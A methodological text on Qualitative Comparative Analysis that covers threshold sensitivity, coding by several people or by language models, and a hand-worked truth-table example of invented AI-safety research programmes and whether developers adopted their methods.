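Fuzzy scores keep differences that crisp scores remove. If the threshold is 15 people, teams of 16 and 80 both get a crisp score of 1, but the direct method gives them fuzzy scores of 0.53 and 1.00. The truth table still depends on which side of 0.5 each score falls, so a team of 16 is classed with a team of 80 and not with a team of 14.

*Making degreeness count in QCA* (Rutten, 2025) argues that QCA depends on thresholds even when it uses fuzzy sets. The partial scores have no role when the analyst simplifies the truth table. They do affect consistency, and Rutten thinks they can distort it. A case that scores 0.65 for a recipe and 0.55 for the outcome has both, yet it counts partly against the recipe because its outcome score is lower. A case that scores 0.2 for the recipe and 0.7 for the outcome counts in the recipe's favour, even though it does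 not have the recipe.

Rutten's alternative is to describe cases with verbal grades, such as "somewhat" and "considerably", and convert these to 0 or 1 for the calculations. The researcher then repeats the analysis with the dividing line at a higher or lower grade. This would suit a dozen programmes well, since a reader could follow each change by hand. But within each analysis, a programme that barely qualifies as well-staffed counts as much as a huge one.

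With so few cases, moving one programme across a threshold can change the result. If the team of 20 was the only case in its row of the truth table, moving it turns that row into an unobserved combination. If it joins a row where the other programme had a different outcome, that row becomes contradictory. A study with four conditions, each with one programme that could reasonably fall on either side of the threshold, has 2^4 = 16 defensible truth tables.

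Thresholds can also bias the results. Ragin warns that setting the threshold for a condition too high can make the condition look sufficient, and setting it too low can make it look necessary. Suppose only programmes with more than 60 researchers count as well staffed, and just one programme is that large. If a developer adopted that programme's method, good staffing will appear sufficient for adoption. If every programme with more than three researchers counts instead, nearly all the programmes whose methods were adopted will be well staffed, and good staffing will appear necessary. Ragin therefore wants every study to include a table of its thresholds, with the reasons for them in an appendix.

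### How much small changes matter

Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, reran three published studies to see how sensitive their results were. One of them, by Ahn and Lee, used years as cases to explain high welfare spending in South Korea. Krogslund and colleagues moved the dividing lines at random by up to 1%, 2.5% or 5%. For each size of change they ran 10,000 simulations, pairing each of 100 random shifts with each of 100 randomly chosen values for the minimum consistency a truth-table row needs to count as leading to the outcome. In the three-condition model they report in detail, shifts of up to 2.5% more than doubled the number of different solutions.

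The second study, Samford's analysis of rapid trade liberalisation in Latin America, had 61 cases and seven conditions, and its results were more robust. Shifts of up to 5% made little difference as long as the required consistency was above 0.5. Below that, even a 1% shift changed the results, but this hardly matters in practice because most reviewers expect a minimum of about 0.8. Samford's results were more sensitive to the consistency requirement. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the explanation.

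The third study, by Koenig-Archibugi, covered 15 European Union governments and had no dividing line that could be moved in the same way, so Krogslund and colleagues changed all the scores slightly instead. The results were stable with changes of up to 1% but began to shift at 2.5%.

Krogslund and colleagues also added a condition made of random numbers to each study. It appeared in 75% of the solutions for South Korea, 99% of those for Latin America and all of those for the European Union. These figures are alarming, but they come from consistency requirements drawn from the full range of 0 to 1, including many that no careful researcher would use, so they do not show how often a random condition would appear at a requirement of 0.8.

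The usual reply to such criticism is that thresholds should come from knowledge of the subject. This reply has some merit, because Ahn and Lee had calibrated their data so that equal numbers of years fell on each side of the threshold, which amounts to using the median, and Rubinson and colleagues advise against that. But Krogslund and colleagues doubt that any expert knows enough to choose between two nearly identical thresholds. In 2005, ten countries, including Hungary, Oman and Saudi Arabia, had a national income per head within 10% of the world mean, and it is hard to say exactly where among them the threshold for being rich should fall.

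For a dozen research programmes, shifts of a few percent matter less. Moving a dividing line of 15 researchers by 5% changes it by less than one person, so it can affect only a team of exactly 15. The more serious problem is that reasonable people could disagree by much more than 5%. For example, one person might draw the line at 15 and another at 22, which is 47% higher. Knowledge of the subject can rule out a line at 3 or at 100, but it probably cannot settle the choice between 15 and 22.

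Rutten accepts that several calibrations may be plausible and does not think the most stable one is necessarily the best. He also recommends revising the calibration if the solution makes no sense. That is risky with twelve cases, because a researcher who keeps moving thresholds will probably find recipes that look sensible, whether or not they are right. It would be safer to write down the thresholds before running the analysis and to report every later change with its reason. Krogslund and colleagues suggest showing readers the results for many settings before arguing for one.

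### Repeating the analysis across thresholds

*ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) presents ThSQCA, a package for the statistical language R that makes this easier by repeating an analysis across a range of thresholds and listing the solution for each. It can vary the threshold for the outcome, one condition, several conditions, or the outcome and conditions together.

Toyoda demonstrates the package on a practice data set with three conditions, X1, X2 and X3. In one run the package tries cuts of 6 and 7 for each condition, which makes eight combinations and produces five different solutions. Four of the eight combinations are enough to show the problem:

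| Cut for X1 | Cut for X2 | Cut for X3 | Solution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 6 | `X1*X2*~X3` | 0.27 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | `X3` | 0.58 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | `X1*X2` | 0.30 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | `X3 + X1*X2` | 0.88 |

The first two rows differ only by one point in the cut for X3, but the absence of X3 is part of the only recipe in one row, while X3 is sufficient by itself in the other. All four solutions have a consistency above 0.8, so a researcher who had tried only one set of cuts would have had no sign that the result depended on them.

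Changing the threshold for the outcome is a little different, because it can change which outcome the study explains. In Toyoda's example, the solution is the same with outcome thresholds of 6 and 7, but the package finds no solution at 8. In a study of research programmes, getting a method tried may take less than getting it into a released model, so different recipes for the two would not necessarily mean the results are fragile.

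The package is limited by how quickly the number of analyses grows, since five conditions with five possible cuts each already require 3,125. It also varies only crisp cuts, although it can include conditions the researcher has already scored as fuzzy sets. Toyoda leaves varying the three fuzzy thresholds to future work.

Small studies have an advantage here, because moving a threshold can change a crisp analysis only if it reclassifies a case. Twelve programmes with twelve different headcounts can be split by headcount in only eleven ways that leave at least one programme on each side, and knowledge of the subject will rule out most of these. A researcher could therefore report the result for every defensible split.

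### Scoring by several people

Coders still have to apply even clear thresholds to the evidence. BetterEvaluation's guide stresses that a definition should state when and where a condition counts as present, so that coders treat all cases alike. It also suggests involving stakeholders in defining success and writing the rubrics. Stakeholders in research programmes could contribute useful knowledge, but staff should not score their own programmes.

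Ideally, two people score every programme separately, using the same evidence and written rules. They can practise first on programmes outside the study. Neither should see the other's scores until both have finished, because otherwise their agreement shows little about whether the rules are clear.

The coders who score the conditions should also not see evidence about the outcome. Someone who knows that a developer adopted a method may read a vague remark about "conversations with the developer" as a sign of close ties. Close ties would then go with adoption in the analysis partly because the coder had assumed they do. To prevent this, one person can remove all mention of adoption from the files, and somebody else can score the outcome.

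In a small field, it is difficult to find coders who can score the programmes without knowing their outcomes. Anyone who knows a dozen prominent research programmes well will probably also know which of them succeeded, while a coder who doesn't know the programmes may misunderstand the evidence. One compromise is to have outsiders score first and let specialists propose corrections, each with a written reason. Keeping both sets of scores would let readers check whether the result depends on the specialists' corrections.

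Researchers often summarise agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders each give a 1 to nine of twelve programmes and a 0 to the other three, and they agree on ten of the twelve, a raw agreement of 0.83. By chance alone they would be expected to agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 of the programmes, so kappa is (10/12 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or only about 0.56.

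With only twelve cases, a list of the coders' disagreements is more useful than a single measure of agreement. A programme scored 0.67 by one coder and 1.0 by the other stays in the same truth-table row, but if the scores are 0.33 and 0.67, the row depends on which score the researcher accepts. The researcher can record both scores and the reason for choosing one, then run the analysis again with the other.

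### Language models as coders

Language models could do some of this work, and recent studies have compared them with human coders. *Testing the Potential*, a 2025 preprint that mentions QCA as an application, had two models classify academic documents over 25 rounds. Measured against human coding, both models were more than 70% accurate at first. Adjustments raised this to as much as 90%, with little further gain after about 15 rounds.

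The results of other studies depend on the task and on the humans in the comparison. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, found that models reproduced experts' annotations of Spanish news articles better than hired coders did on all five tasks, including spotting subtle political criticism. By contrast, *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) found that seven models fell well short of reliable coding when annotating 567 excerpts for 121 features of rituals. They did especially poorly on long texts, ambiguous concepts and graded scales, which are all common in QCA. The models also had difficulty with features that human coders disagreed about, so a better model will not make up for a vague rubric.

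All three studies used older models than those available at the end of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But QCA needs high accuracy, because one wrong score can put a case in the wrong row. If a coder, human or machine, gets one in ten yes-or-no scores wrong at random, a programme with four conditions has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of being in the right row, so about four of the twelve programmes would be in the wrong row.

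Language models are also difficult to blind. A researcher can remove all mention of adoption from a file, but a model may have learned during training which programmes succeeded. Removing names helps only if the model cannot identify the programme from the rest of the description. Running the same model twice does not replace a second coder, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes. It would be safer to have two people and a model score the programmes, with the people rechecking the evidence wherever the model's scores differed from theirs.

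## From a table of cases to recipes: twelve programmes worked by hand

The twelve research programmes in this example are invented, and so are their scores. Each developed a method for making AI models safer. The outcome is adoption by a developer within three years of the programme's first publication. Every set is crisp, and there are four conditions:

- T: the programme had close ties to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models.
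- C: its method was cheap to adopt.
- M: people could measure the progress that the method made.
- P: someone outside the developers, such as a regulator or a large customer, pressed them to adopt the method.

| Programme | T | C | M | P | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
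| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Programmes 1 to 6 succeeded and programmes 7 to 12 failed. Even without formal analysis, the table shows that five of the six successes had a cheap method and that both programmes with outside pressure succeeded. Ties to a developer helped less reliably, since programmes 7 and 8 had them and failed.

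### Testing for necessary conditions

For a necessary condition, consistency is the share of successes that have it. Coverage is the share of programmes with the condition that succeeded.

| Condition | Successes that have it | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| C | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| M | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| P | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

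A cheap method comes closest, at 0.83, but falls below the usual minimum of 0.9 because programme 6 succeeded with an expensive one. That minimum is strict for a study of this size, since one exception among six successes lowers any condition to 0.83. A condition with one exception can score above 0.9 only if the study has at least eleven successes.

Analysts can also test conditions joined by "or". Every success had a cheap method or outside pressure, so `C + P` has a consistency of 1. So do `T + P`, `C + M` and `T + M`, which makes four of the six possible pairs. Coverage helps to distinguish these pairs, because it is lower for trivial conditions that most of the failures also meet. Eleven of the twelve programmes had ties or measurable progress, so `T + M` has a coverage of only 6/11, or 0.55, compared with 6/7, or 0.86, for `C + P`. Even so, a researcher would need some reason to think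 that a cheap method and outside pressure can substitute for each other, perhaps that either makes it hard for a developer to refuse.

### Filling in the truth table

Four conditions give sixteen possible combinations, and the researcher puts each programme in the row that matches its scores.

| T | C | M | P | Programmes | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3, 4 | 1 |
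| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10, 11 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The programmes fill nine rows. The other seven are unobserved combinations, including all four in which a programme has both ties to a developer and outside pressure.

No row contains a contradiction, but only three rows have more than one programme, and each of those has two. If coin flips had decided the outcomes, all three pairs would still have matched one time in eight, so the lack of contradictions is only modest evidence that these four conditions matter.

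In a larger study some rows would be mixed, so the minimum consistency for a row would matter. Rubinson and Ragin recommend at least 0.75 when the cases are individuals and 0.80 when they are larger units, such as organisations. They add that small studies of such units often require 0.90, 0.95 or 1. With a dozen programmes the choice hardly matters. One failure in a row of four reduces its consistency to 0.75, so a minimum of 0.80 allows no exceptions in any row with fewer than five programmes.

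### Pairing rows that differ in one condition

The next step, minimisation, shortens the table into recipes. If two rows both lead to adoption and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference in that setting, and the analyst can drop it. *The Logical Minimization*, another chapter of Dușa's handbook, gives the rule behind this:

`A*B + A*~B = A`

Four rows lead to adoption, which makes six pairs to compare. Only two of these pairs differ in a single condition:

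- Programmes 1 and 2 have `T*C*M*~P`, and programmes 3 and 4 have `T*C*~M*~P`. They differ only in M, so both rows reduce to `T*C*~P`.
- Programme 5 has `~T*C*M*P`, and programme 6 has `~T*~C*M*P`. They differ only in C, so both rows reduce to `~T*M*P`.

The two shorter combinations differ from each other in more than one way, so the process stops there. The result is:

`T*C*~P + ~T*M*P → adoption`

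Developers adopted cheap methods from programmes with close ties to them when there was no outside pressure. They also adopted methods with measurable progress from programmes without such ties when there was outside pressure. These two recipes make up the conservative solution, which assumes nothing about the seven unobserved combinations. The parsimonious and intermediate solutions add assumptions about those combinations to get shorter recipes.

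`~P` appears in the first recipe because none of the programmes with ties faced outside pressure, so nobody can tell whether pressure would have made a difference to them. It does not mean that pressure gets in the way. For the same reason, `~T` in the second recipe does not mean that a programme should avoid knowing anyone at a developer.

Both recipes have a consistency of 1, because every programme that fits them succeeded. The first covers four of the six successes (a coverage of 0.67) and the second covers two (0.33). Ragin, in *Set Relations in Social Research*, illustrates the difference between consistency and coverage with two invented tables on education and poverty. In both, about 96% of highly educated people avoid poverty. But highly educated people make up 33% of those who avoid poverty in one table and only 3% in the other, so education is a much less common way of avoiding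 poverty in the second.

A recipe with low coverage can still be worth knowing about. As Rubinson and colleagues put it, most lung cancer comes from smoking, but that is no reason to ignore the other causes. The second recipe is weak because so few programmes support it. Ragin considers a perfect record of three cases out of three less convincing than 17 out of 20, because three cases might easily agree by accident. He mentions testing against a benchmark of 0.65. If 65% of cases succeeded whatever their conditions, two cases would both succeed 42% of the time, three would all succeed 27% of the time, and four 18%, so neither recipe comes near the usual 5% limit. A recipe with no exceptions would need seven cases to pass, and this study has only six successes.

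### Why the failures need their own analysis

The same procedure applied to the five rows without adoption takes two rounds. In the first round, five of the ten possible pairs differ in a single condition:

| Programmes compared | Condition dropped | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with 8 | M | `T*~C*~P` |
| 7 with 10 and 11 | T | `~C*M*~P` |
| 8 with 12 | T | `~C*~M*~P` |
| 9 with 10 and 11 | C | `~T*M*~P` |
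| 10 and 11 with 12 | M | `~T*~C*~P` |

In the second round, `T*~C*~P` and `~T*~C*~P` differ only in T and reduce to `~C*~P`. `~C*M*~P` and `~C*~M*~P` differ only in M and reduce to the same term. `~T*M*~P` cannot be combined with any other term, so it stays as it is.

The analyst then checks whether every remaining combination is needed. *The Three Phases of Comparative Research Using QCA*, a set of lecture slides, has an invented example about countries that adopt universal pensions. Pairing rows leaves three combinations: left-wing rule with ethnic diversity, left-wing rule with economic growth, and ethnic homogeneity with economic growth. The second is redundant, because a growing country under left-wing rule is either diverse or homogeneous and so already falls under one of the other two. Among the failed programmes nothing is redundant. Only `~C*~P` accounts for programmes 7, 8 and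 12, and only `~T*M*~P` accounts for programme 9. The solution is:

`~C*~P + ~T*M*~P → no adoption`

Expensive methods failed when there was no outside pressure. Methods with measurable progress also failed when their programmes had neither ties nor outside pressure. The table gives little reason to think that measurable progress contributed to failure, and it would be odd if it did. Measurable progress (M) remains in the second recipe because no programme had a cheap method and none of the other conditions. If such a programme had existed and failed, the recipe would have shortened to `~T*~P`.

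The two recipes for failure overlap, since programmes 10 and 11 fit both. Raw coverage counts every failure that fits a recipe, while unique coverage counts only those that fit no other recipe.

| Recipe | Programmes | Raw coverage | Unique coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~C*~P` | 7, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| `~T*M*~P` | 9, 10, 11 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The two raw figures add up to 1.33 because both include programmes 10 and 11. The unique figures add up to 0.67 because they exclude this overlap, which accounts for the remaining third. The recipes for adoption have no overlap, since one requires ties and the other requires their absence, so their raw and unique coverage are equal.

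The gap can be much larger in real data. Ragin analysed which young white men in an American survey avoided poverty. High test scores combined with high parental income had a raw coverage of 20% but a unique coverage of only 4%, because most of these men had also been to college, which was a recipe by itself. According to Rubinson and colleagues, very low unique coverage often means that several recipes are variants of one. They advise looking first at the cases in the overlap. Here, that would mean asking whether programmes 10 and 11 failed because of their cost, their lack of ties, or some reason that applies to both.

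The failure analysis also has a necessary condition, the absence of outside pressure (`~P`). Its consistency is 1 because none of the six failures had outside pressure, and its coverage is 0.60 because four successes had none either. This result is equivalent to saying that both programmes with pressure succeeded, so it rests on just those two cases.

Reversing the solution for adoption would have given a different answer from analysing failure separately. The two recipes for adoption describe four of the sixteen combinations, so their logical opposite describes the other twelve. Seven of those twelve occurred in no programme. One of these seven combines ties, a cheap method, measurable progress and outside pressure, and the reversed formula would classify a programme with that combination as a failure. The separate analysis describes only the five combinations in which programmes failed.

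### When cases in the same row disagree

Suppose the researcher had started with only T, C and M. The twelve programmes would then fill seven of the eight rows, giving much better diversity, but two rows would contain contradictions. Programme 5 succeeded and programme 9 failed, although both had cheap methods, measurable progress and no ties. Programme 6 succeeded while programmes 10 and 11 failed, although all three had only measurable progress.

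Contradictions also turn up in real studies. TASO reproduces a table of 18 European countries between the world wars, with the survival of democracy as the outcome. Sweden, France and Austria share a row because all three were fairly rich, literate and industrial without being very urban, but democracy broke down in Austria and survived in the other two. Another row puts Finland, where democracy survived, with Hungary, Poland and Estonia, where it broke down.

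Rubinson and Ragin mention ordinary random variation as a possible explanation, besides a scoring mistake or a missing condition. They advise returning to the cases to find out which applies. For programmes 5 and 9, the researcher would first recheck the evidence. The coder may have missed an informal arrangement between programme 5 and a developer, or a developer may have adopted programme 9's method without announcing it. The researcher should also recheck the programmes that pose no problem, since otherwise they will correct only the mistakes that spoil the result.

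TASO also suggests moving the threshold for a condition. This can be reasonable if the case evidence shows that the old threshold was in the wrong place, but the new one has to apply to every programme. Suppose a looser definition of close ties reclassified only programmes 5 and 6 as having them. Both contradictions would disappear, but programme 6 would then have the same combination of conditions as programme 7, which failed, and this would create a new contradiction.

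Adding a condition is the most tempting remedy for contradictions because it can only split rows, so it never creates a new contradiction. Here, adding outside pressure (P) separates programme 5 from 9, and 6 from 10 and 11, which gives the nine-row table without contradictions. If interviews had shown that a regulator's demands led developers to adopt the methods of programmes 5 and 6, including P would be justified.

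However, an irrelevant condition could also have removed both contradictions. Suppose the researcher tossed a coin to give each programme a 1 or a 0 on some new condition. Programmes 5 and 9 would get different scores half the time, and programme 6 would differ from both 10 and 11 a quarter of the time. Such a condition therefore has a one-in-eight chance of removing both contradictions. A researcher who tried five of them would have a 49% chance of finding at least one that worked, and one who tried ten would have a 74% chance. The new solution would have perfect consistency and cover every success, just as the one with P does. Readers can judge this risk only if the researcher reports the original contradictions and every condition tried.

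The researcher can also leave the contradictions in place. With T, C and M, the two mixed rows have consistencies of 1/2 and 1/3, too low to count as leading to adoption. The remaining rows give a simple solution:

`T*C → adoption`

It has a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 0.67. This is a respectable result, since the solution is shorter than the four-condition one and leaves one combination unobserved instead of seven. It does not explain programmes 5 and 6, two of the six successes, so the researcher would have to study those individually. *Set analysis* (2024), a textbook chapter on the method, argues that perfect consistency is an unrealistic standard because many causes are at work at once and contradictory cases will always exist.

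Another honest option is to report more than one treatment of the mixed rows. *The Three Phases of Comparative Research Using QCA* does this for 53 social movement groups, some of which won new advantages for the people they represented. Of the 20 rows that contain groups, four are mixed. The strictest version counts a row as a success only if all its groups won new advantages. The middle version also counts a row in which six of seven groups did so, and the loosest counts any row in which at least one did. The conservative solutions for the three versions have three, four and six recipes respectively.

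The two stricter versions also do not require the solution to cover a row whose only evidence is one successful group. Under that rule, the recipe `~T*M*P` would disappear from the invented example, because programmes 5 and 6 are each alone in their rows.

### Consistency and coverage for fuzzy sets

With fuzzy scores, a programme can partly fit a recipe. Its score for the recipe is its lowest score among the recipe's conditions. A programme that scores 0.8 for T, 0.7 for C and 0.2 for P scores 0.8 for `~P`, so it scores 0.7 for `T*C*~P`.

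With *x* as the score for the recipe and *y* as the score for the outcome, the two measures are:

`consistency = sum of min(x, y) / sum of x`

`coverage = sum of min(x, y) / sum of y`

Here min(*x*, *y*) is the smaller of a programme's two scores. A programme is fully consistent with the recipe if its outcome score is at least as high as its recipe score. With crisp scores, the formulas give the same proportions as before. For a necessary condition, the second formula gives consistency and the first gives coverage.

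Ragin prefers this version to his earlier one, the share of consistent cases, because it penalises large misses more than small ones. In his example of twelve countries, one case with a score of 1.0 for the condition and 0.9 for the outcome lowers consistency from 1 to 0.98. If the outcome score is 0.3 instead, consistency falls to 0.86.

Four more invented programmes show how the formulas can mislead. The last two columns are needed for a correction.

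| Programme | Recipe, x | Outcome, y | min(x, y) | Non-outcome, 1 − y | min(x, y, 1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Consistency is 2.0/2.4, or 0.83, which passes the usual minimum of 0.8. Coverage is also high, at 2.0/2.2, or 0.91. But the fourth programme contradicts the recipe, because it is more in the recipe than out of it and more out of the outcome than in it. If the researcher rounds every score to 0 or 1, three programmes have the recipe and only two of those have the outcome, so consistency falls to 0.67.

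The score is higher with fuzzy sets partly because some evidence counts for both the outcome and its absence. The third programme's recipe score of 0.3 is below both its outcome score of 0.4 and its non-outcome score of 0.6, so the programme supports adoption and non-adoption equally. As a result, the recipe's consistency with non-adoption is 0.58. With crisp sets, a recipe that is 0.83 consistent with adoption would be only 0.17 consistent with non-adoption.

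The PRI measure, short for proportional reduction in inconsistency, removes this shared part from the top and bottom of the fraction:

`PRI = (sum of min(x, y) − sum of min(x, y, 1 − y)) / (sum of x − sum of min(x, y, 1 − y))`

For the four programmes, the PRI score is (2.0 − 1.1)/(2.4 − 1.1) = 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. PRI scores tend to be lower than ordinary consistency scores, so analysts sometimes accept a minimum of about 0.7, which this recipe narrowly misses.

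The problem occurs with real data too. Rohlfing's *Curiosities of QCA* (2016) describes a study of how national parliaments supervise European Union policy. One truth-table row had a consistency of 0.78, above the minimum of 0.75, although its only member, the Czech Republic, did not have the outcome. Countries outside the row had raised the score. Rohlfing suggests plotting the cases in every row that passes and also requiring a minimum consistency among the row's actual members. With a dozen programmes, this takes only a few minutes.

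### Using the cases without the recipe

Ordinary consistency for crisp sets ignores every case that lacks the recipe. *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods* (De Souter, 2024) argues that this discards evidence. "If a programme has the recipe, it succeeds" is logically equivalent to "if a programme fails, it lacks the recipe", so failures without the recipe should count as support for the claim. De Souter proposes two additional measures. Contrapositive consistency is the share of cases without the outcome that also lack the recipe. Contrapositive coverage is the share of cases without the recipe that also lack the outcome.

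De Souter illustrates the first measure with two invented companies. In both, 110 employees have a recipe for motivation and 100 of them are motivated, which gives a consistency of 0.91. But in the first company 200 of the 211 employees are motivated, so almost any recipe would have about the same consistency. Only one of its 11 unmotivated employees lacks the recipe, which gives a contrapositive consistency of 0.09. The second company has 110 unmotivated employees, 100 of whom lack the recipe, so its contrapositive consistency is 0.91 and the evidence for the recipe is much stronger.

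De Souter tested the measures in a simulation with 50,000 random causal structures and noisy, incomplete data in which 60% to 90% of cases had the outcome. Models that scored well on both new measures were correct far more often than the rest. But few models scored well on both, and many correct ones did not, so De Souter does not recommend rejecting every model with a low score. The simulation used coincidence analysis, a method related to QCA, and De Souter expects the measures to work for QCA too.

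The measures would be most useful for a set of programmes in which nearly all had succeeded. They add less for the twelve invented programmes, half of which succeeded. None of the failures fits a recipe for adoption, so contrapositive consistency is automatically 1 for both recipes. Rounding the fuzzy scores of the other four programmes to 0 and 1 leaves two programmes without the outcome, and only one of these, the third programme, lacks the recipe. Contrapositive consistency is therefore 0.5, another sign that the original 0.83 was too high.

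## Deciding what to assume about combinations no programme has had

The twelve invented programmes fill nine of the sixteen rows of their truth table. The conservative solution, `T*C*~P + ~T*M*P`, uses only those nine rows. An analyst can get shorter recipes by guessing what would have happened in some of the seven empty rows, but the recipes then depend on the guesses.

*Between Complexity and Parsimony* (Ragin and Sonnett, 2004) uses 19 invented countries to illustrate the problem. Six have strong unions and a strong left-wing party, and all six have a generous welfare state. The other thirteen, eight with strong unions and five without, have neither a strong left-wing party nor a generous welfare state. No country combines a strong left-wing party with weak unions. If such a country existed and had a generous welfare state, a strong left-wing party would be enough to explain the outcome.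 If its welfare state were meagre, the explanation would have to include strong unions as well. A quantitative researcher would probably choose the party alone, because that explanation is simpler and fits every country. Someone who had studied the six generous countries would be more reluctant to leave out the unions, since all six have them.

### Finding the shortest solution

For the parsimonious solution, the analyst may count any empty row as an adoption if doing so shortens the result. The quickest way to find this solution by hand is to look for the shortest combinations that some successful programmes had and no failed programme had.

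Outside pressure (P) is the only single condition that passes this test, and it accounts for programmes 5 and 6. Close ties (T) fail because programmes 7 and 8 had them, a cheap method (C) because programme 9 had one, and measurable progress (M) because programmes 7, 9, 10 and 11 had it. The absence of a condition never passes, because each of the four was missing from at least one failed programme.

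Programmes 1 to 4 remain. The pair `T*C` passes the test and covers all four. `C*~M` also passes, but it covers only programmes 3 and 4, so the analyst can leave it out. The result is:

`P + T*C → adoption`

Eight rows of the truth table include outside pressure. Programmes 5 and 6 fill two of them. To conclude that outside pressure is sufficient by itself, the analyst has to count the other six as adoptions. `T*C` requires no further assumptions, because its two empty rows are among those six. The conclusion about outside pressure is therefore based on six untested assumptions and two programmes, both of which also had measurable progress.

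### Easy and difficult counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a case that does not exist. Ragin and Sonnett call a counterfactual easy if it assumes that a successful case would still have succeeded with one more condition in its favour, and difficult if it assumes that the case would have succeeded without a condition that probably helped. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on what researchers already know about the subject. They allow difficult counterfactuals but want a detailed argument and evidence for each.

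The intermediate solution allows only easy ones. The analyst first states an expectation for each condition, in this example that each of the four helps when present. The analyst then goes through the conservative recipes and removes whatever conflicts with the expectations, while keeping every condition that appears in the matching parsimonious recipe:

- **`T*C*~P` becomes `T*C`.** If pressure helps, programmes 1 to 4 would presumably have succeeded with it too, so `~P` can go. T and C stay because the parsimonious recipe contains both.
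- **`~T*M*P` becomes `M*P`.** If ties help, programmes 5 and 6 would presumably have succeeded with them too, so `~T` can go. Dropping M would mean assuming that they would have succeeded without measurable progress, which is a difficult counterfactual.

The intermediate solution is:

`T*C + M*P → adoption`

The next table lists the seven empty rows and shows which of them each solution counts as adoptions.

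| T | C | M | P | Intermediate | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The two solutions differ only on programmes that have outside pressure but no measurable progress. The conservative, intermediate and parsimonious solutions all have a consistency and coverage of 1, because both measures use only programmes that exist. Fit is therefore no reason to prefer one solution over another.

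The conservative solution needs no assumptions as long as it only describes the twelve programmes. But Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, points out that applying it to other cases assumes that none of the empty rows would lead to the outcome. That assumption is hard to believe for a programme with all four conditions in its favour.

### A condition that every success shared

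Ragin and Sonnett apply the three solutions to a real study by Olav Schram Stokke of ten attempts to shame countries that had broken international fishing agreements. Five attempts worked. The study has five conditions and therefore 32 rows, of which only eight contain cases:

- *advice*: the agreement's scientific advisers backed the criticism.
- *commitment*: the country had explicitly broken a conservation rule.
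- *future*: the country would need new deals under the agreement.
- *inconvenience*: the change would be inconvenient for the country.
- *reverberation*: ignoring the criticism would be politically costly at home.

The conservative solution has three recipes of four or five conditions each. The other two are much shorter:

| Solution | Recipes for successful shaming |
|---|---|
| Parsimonious | `~inconvenience + future*reverberation` |
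| Intermediate | `advice*~inconvenience + advice*future*reverberation` |

All five successful attempts had scientific backing, but the parsimonious solution omits it. Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann, who wrote a leading textbook on QCA, traced the omission to the empty rows. To get the parsimonious solution, the analyst has to count 16 of the 24 empty rows as successes, including ten without scientific backing. Schneider and Wagemann proposed forbidding any assumption that contradicts a condition shared by all the successes. In Stokke's study, this rule gives the same answer as the intermediate solution.

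In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, Cooper and Glaesser (2015) object that the rule produces a contradiction when it is also applied to the failures. All five failed attempts asked for something inconvenient, so by the same reasoning a convenient request should always succeed. A convenient request without scientific backing would then have to both succeed and fail. The contradiction disappears only if no such request could ever occur, and Cooper and Glaesser see no obvious reason to believe that. A pattern in five cases is too little evidence for a mechanical rule about cases nobody has seen.

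### How expectations shape the result

Evaluators often begin with a theory of change, an account of how a programme should bring about its results. If they also take their expectations from it, the theory partly determines the solution. For the twelve programmes, changing one expectation at a time gives four different answers:

| Expectation | Intermediate solution |
|---|---|
| All four conditions help | `T*C + M*P` |
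| Measurable progress hinders, the others help | `T*C + P` |
| Outside pressure hinders, the others help | `T*C*~P + M*P` |
| Close ties hinder, the others help | `T*C + ~T*M*P` |

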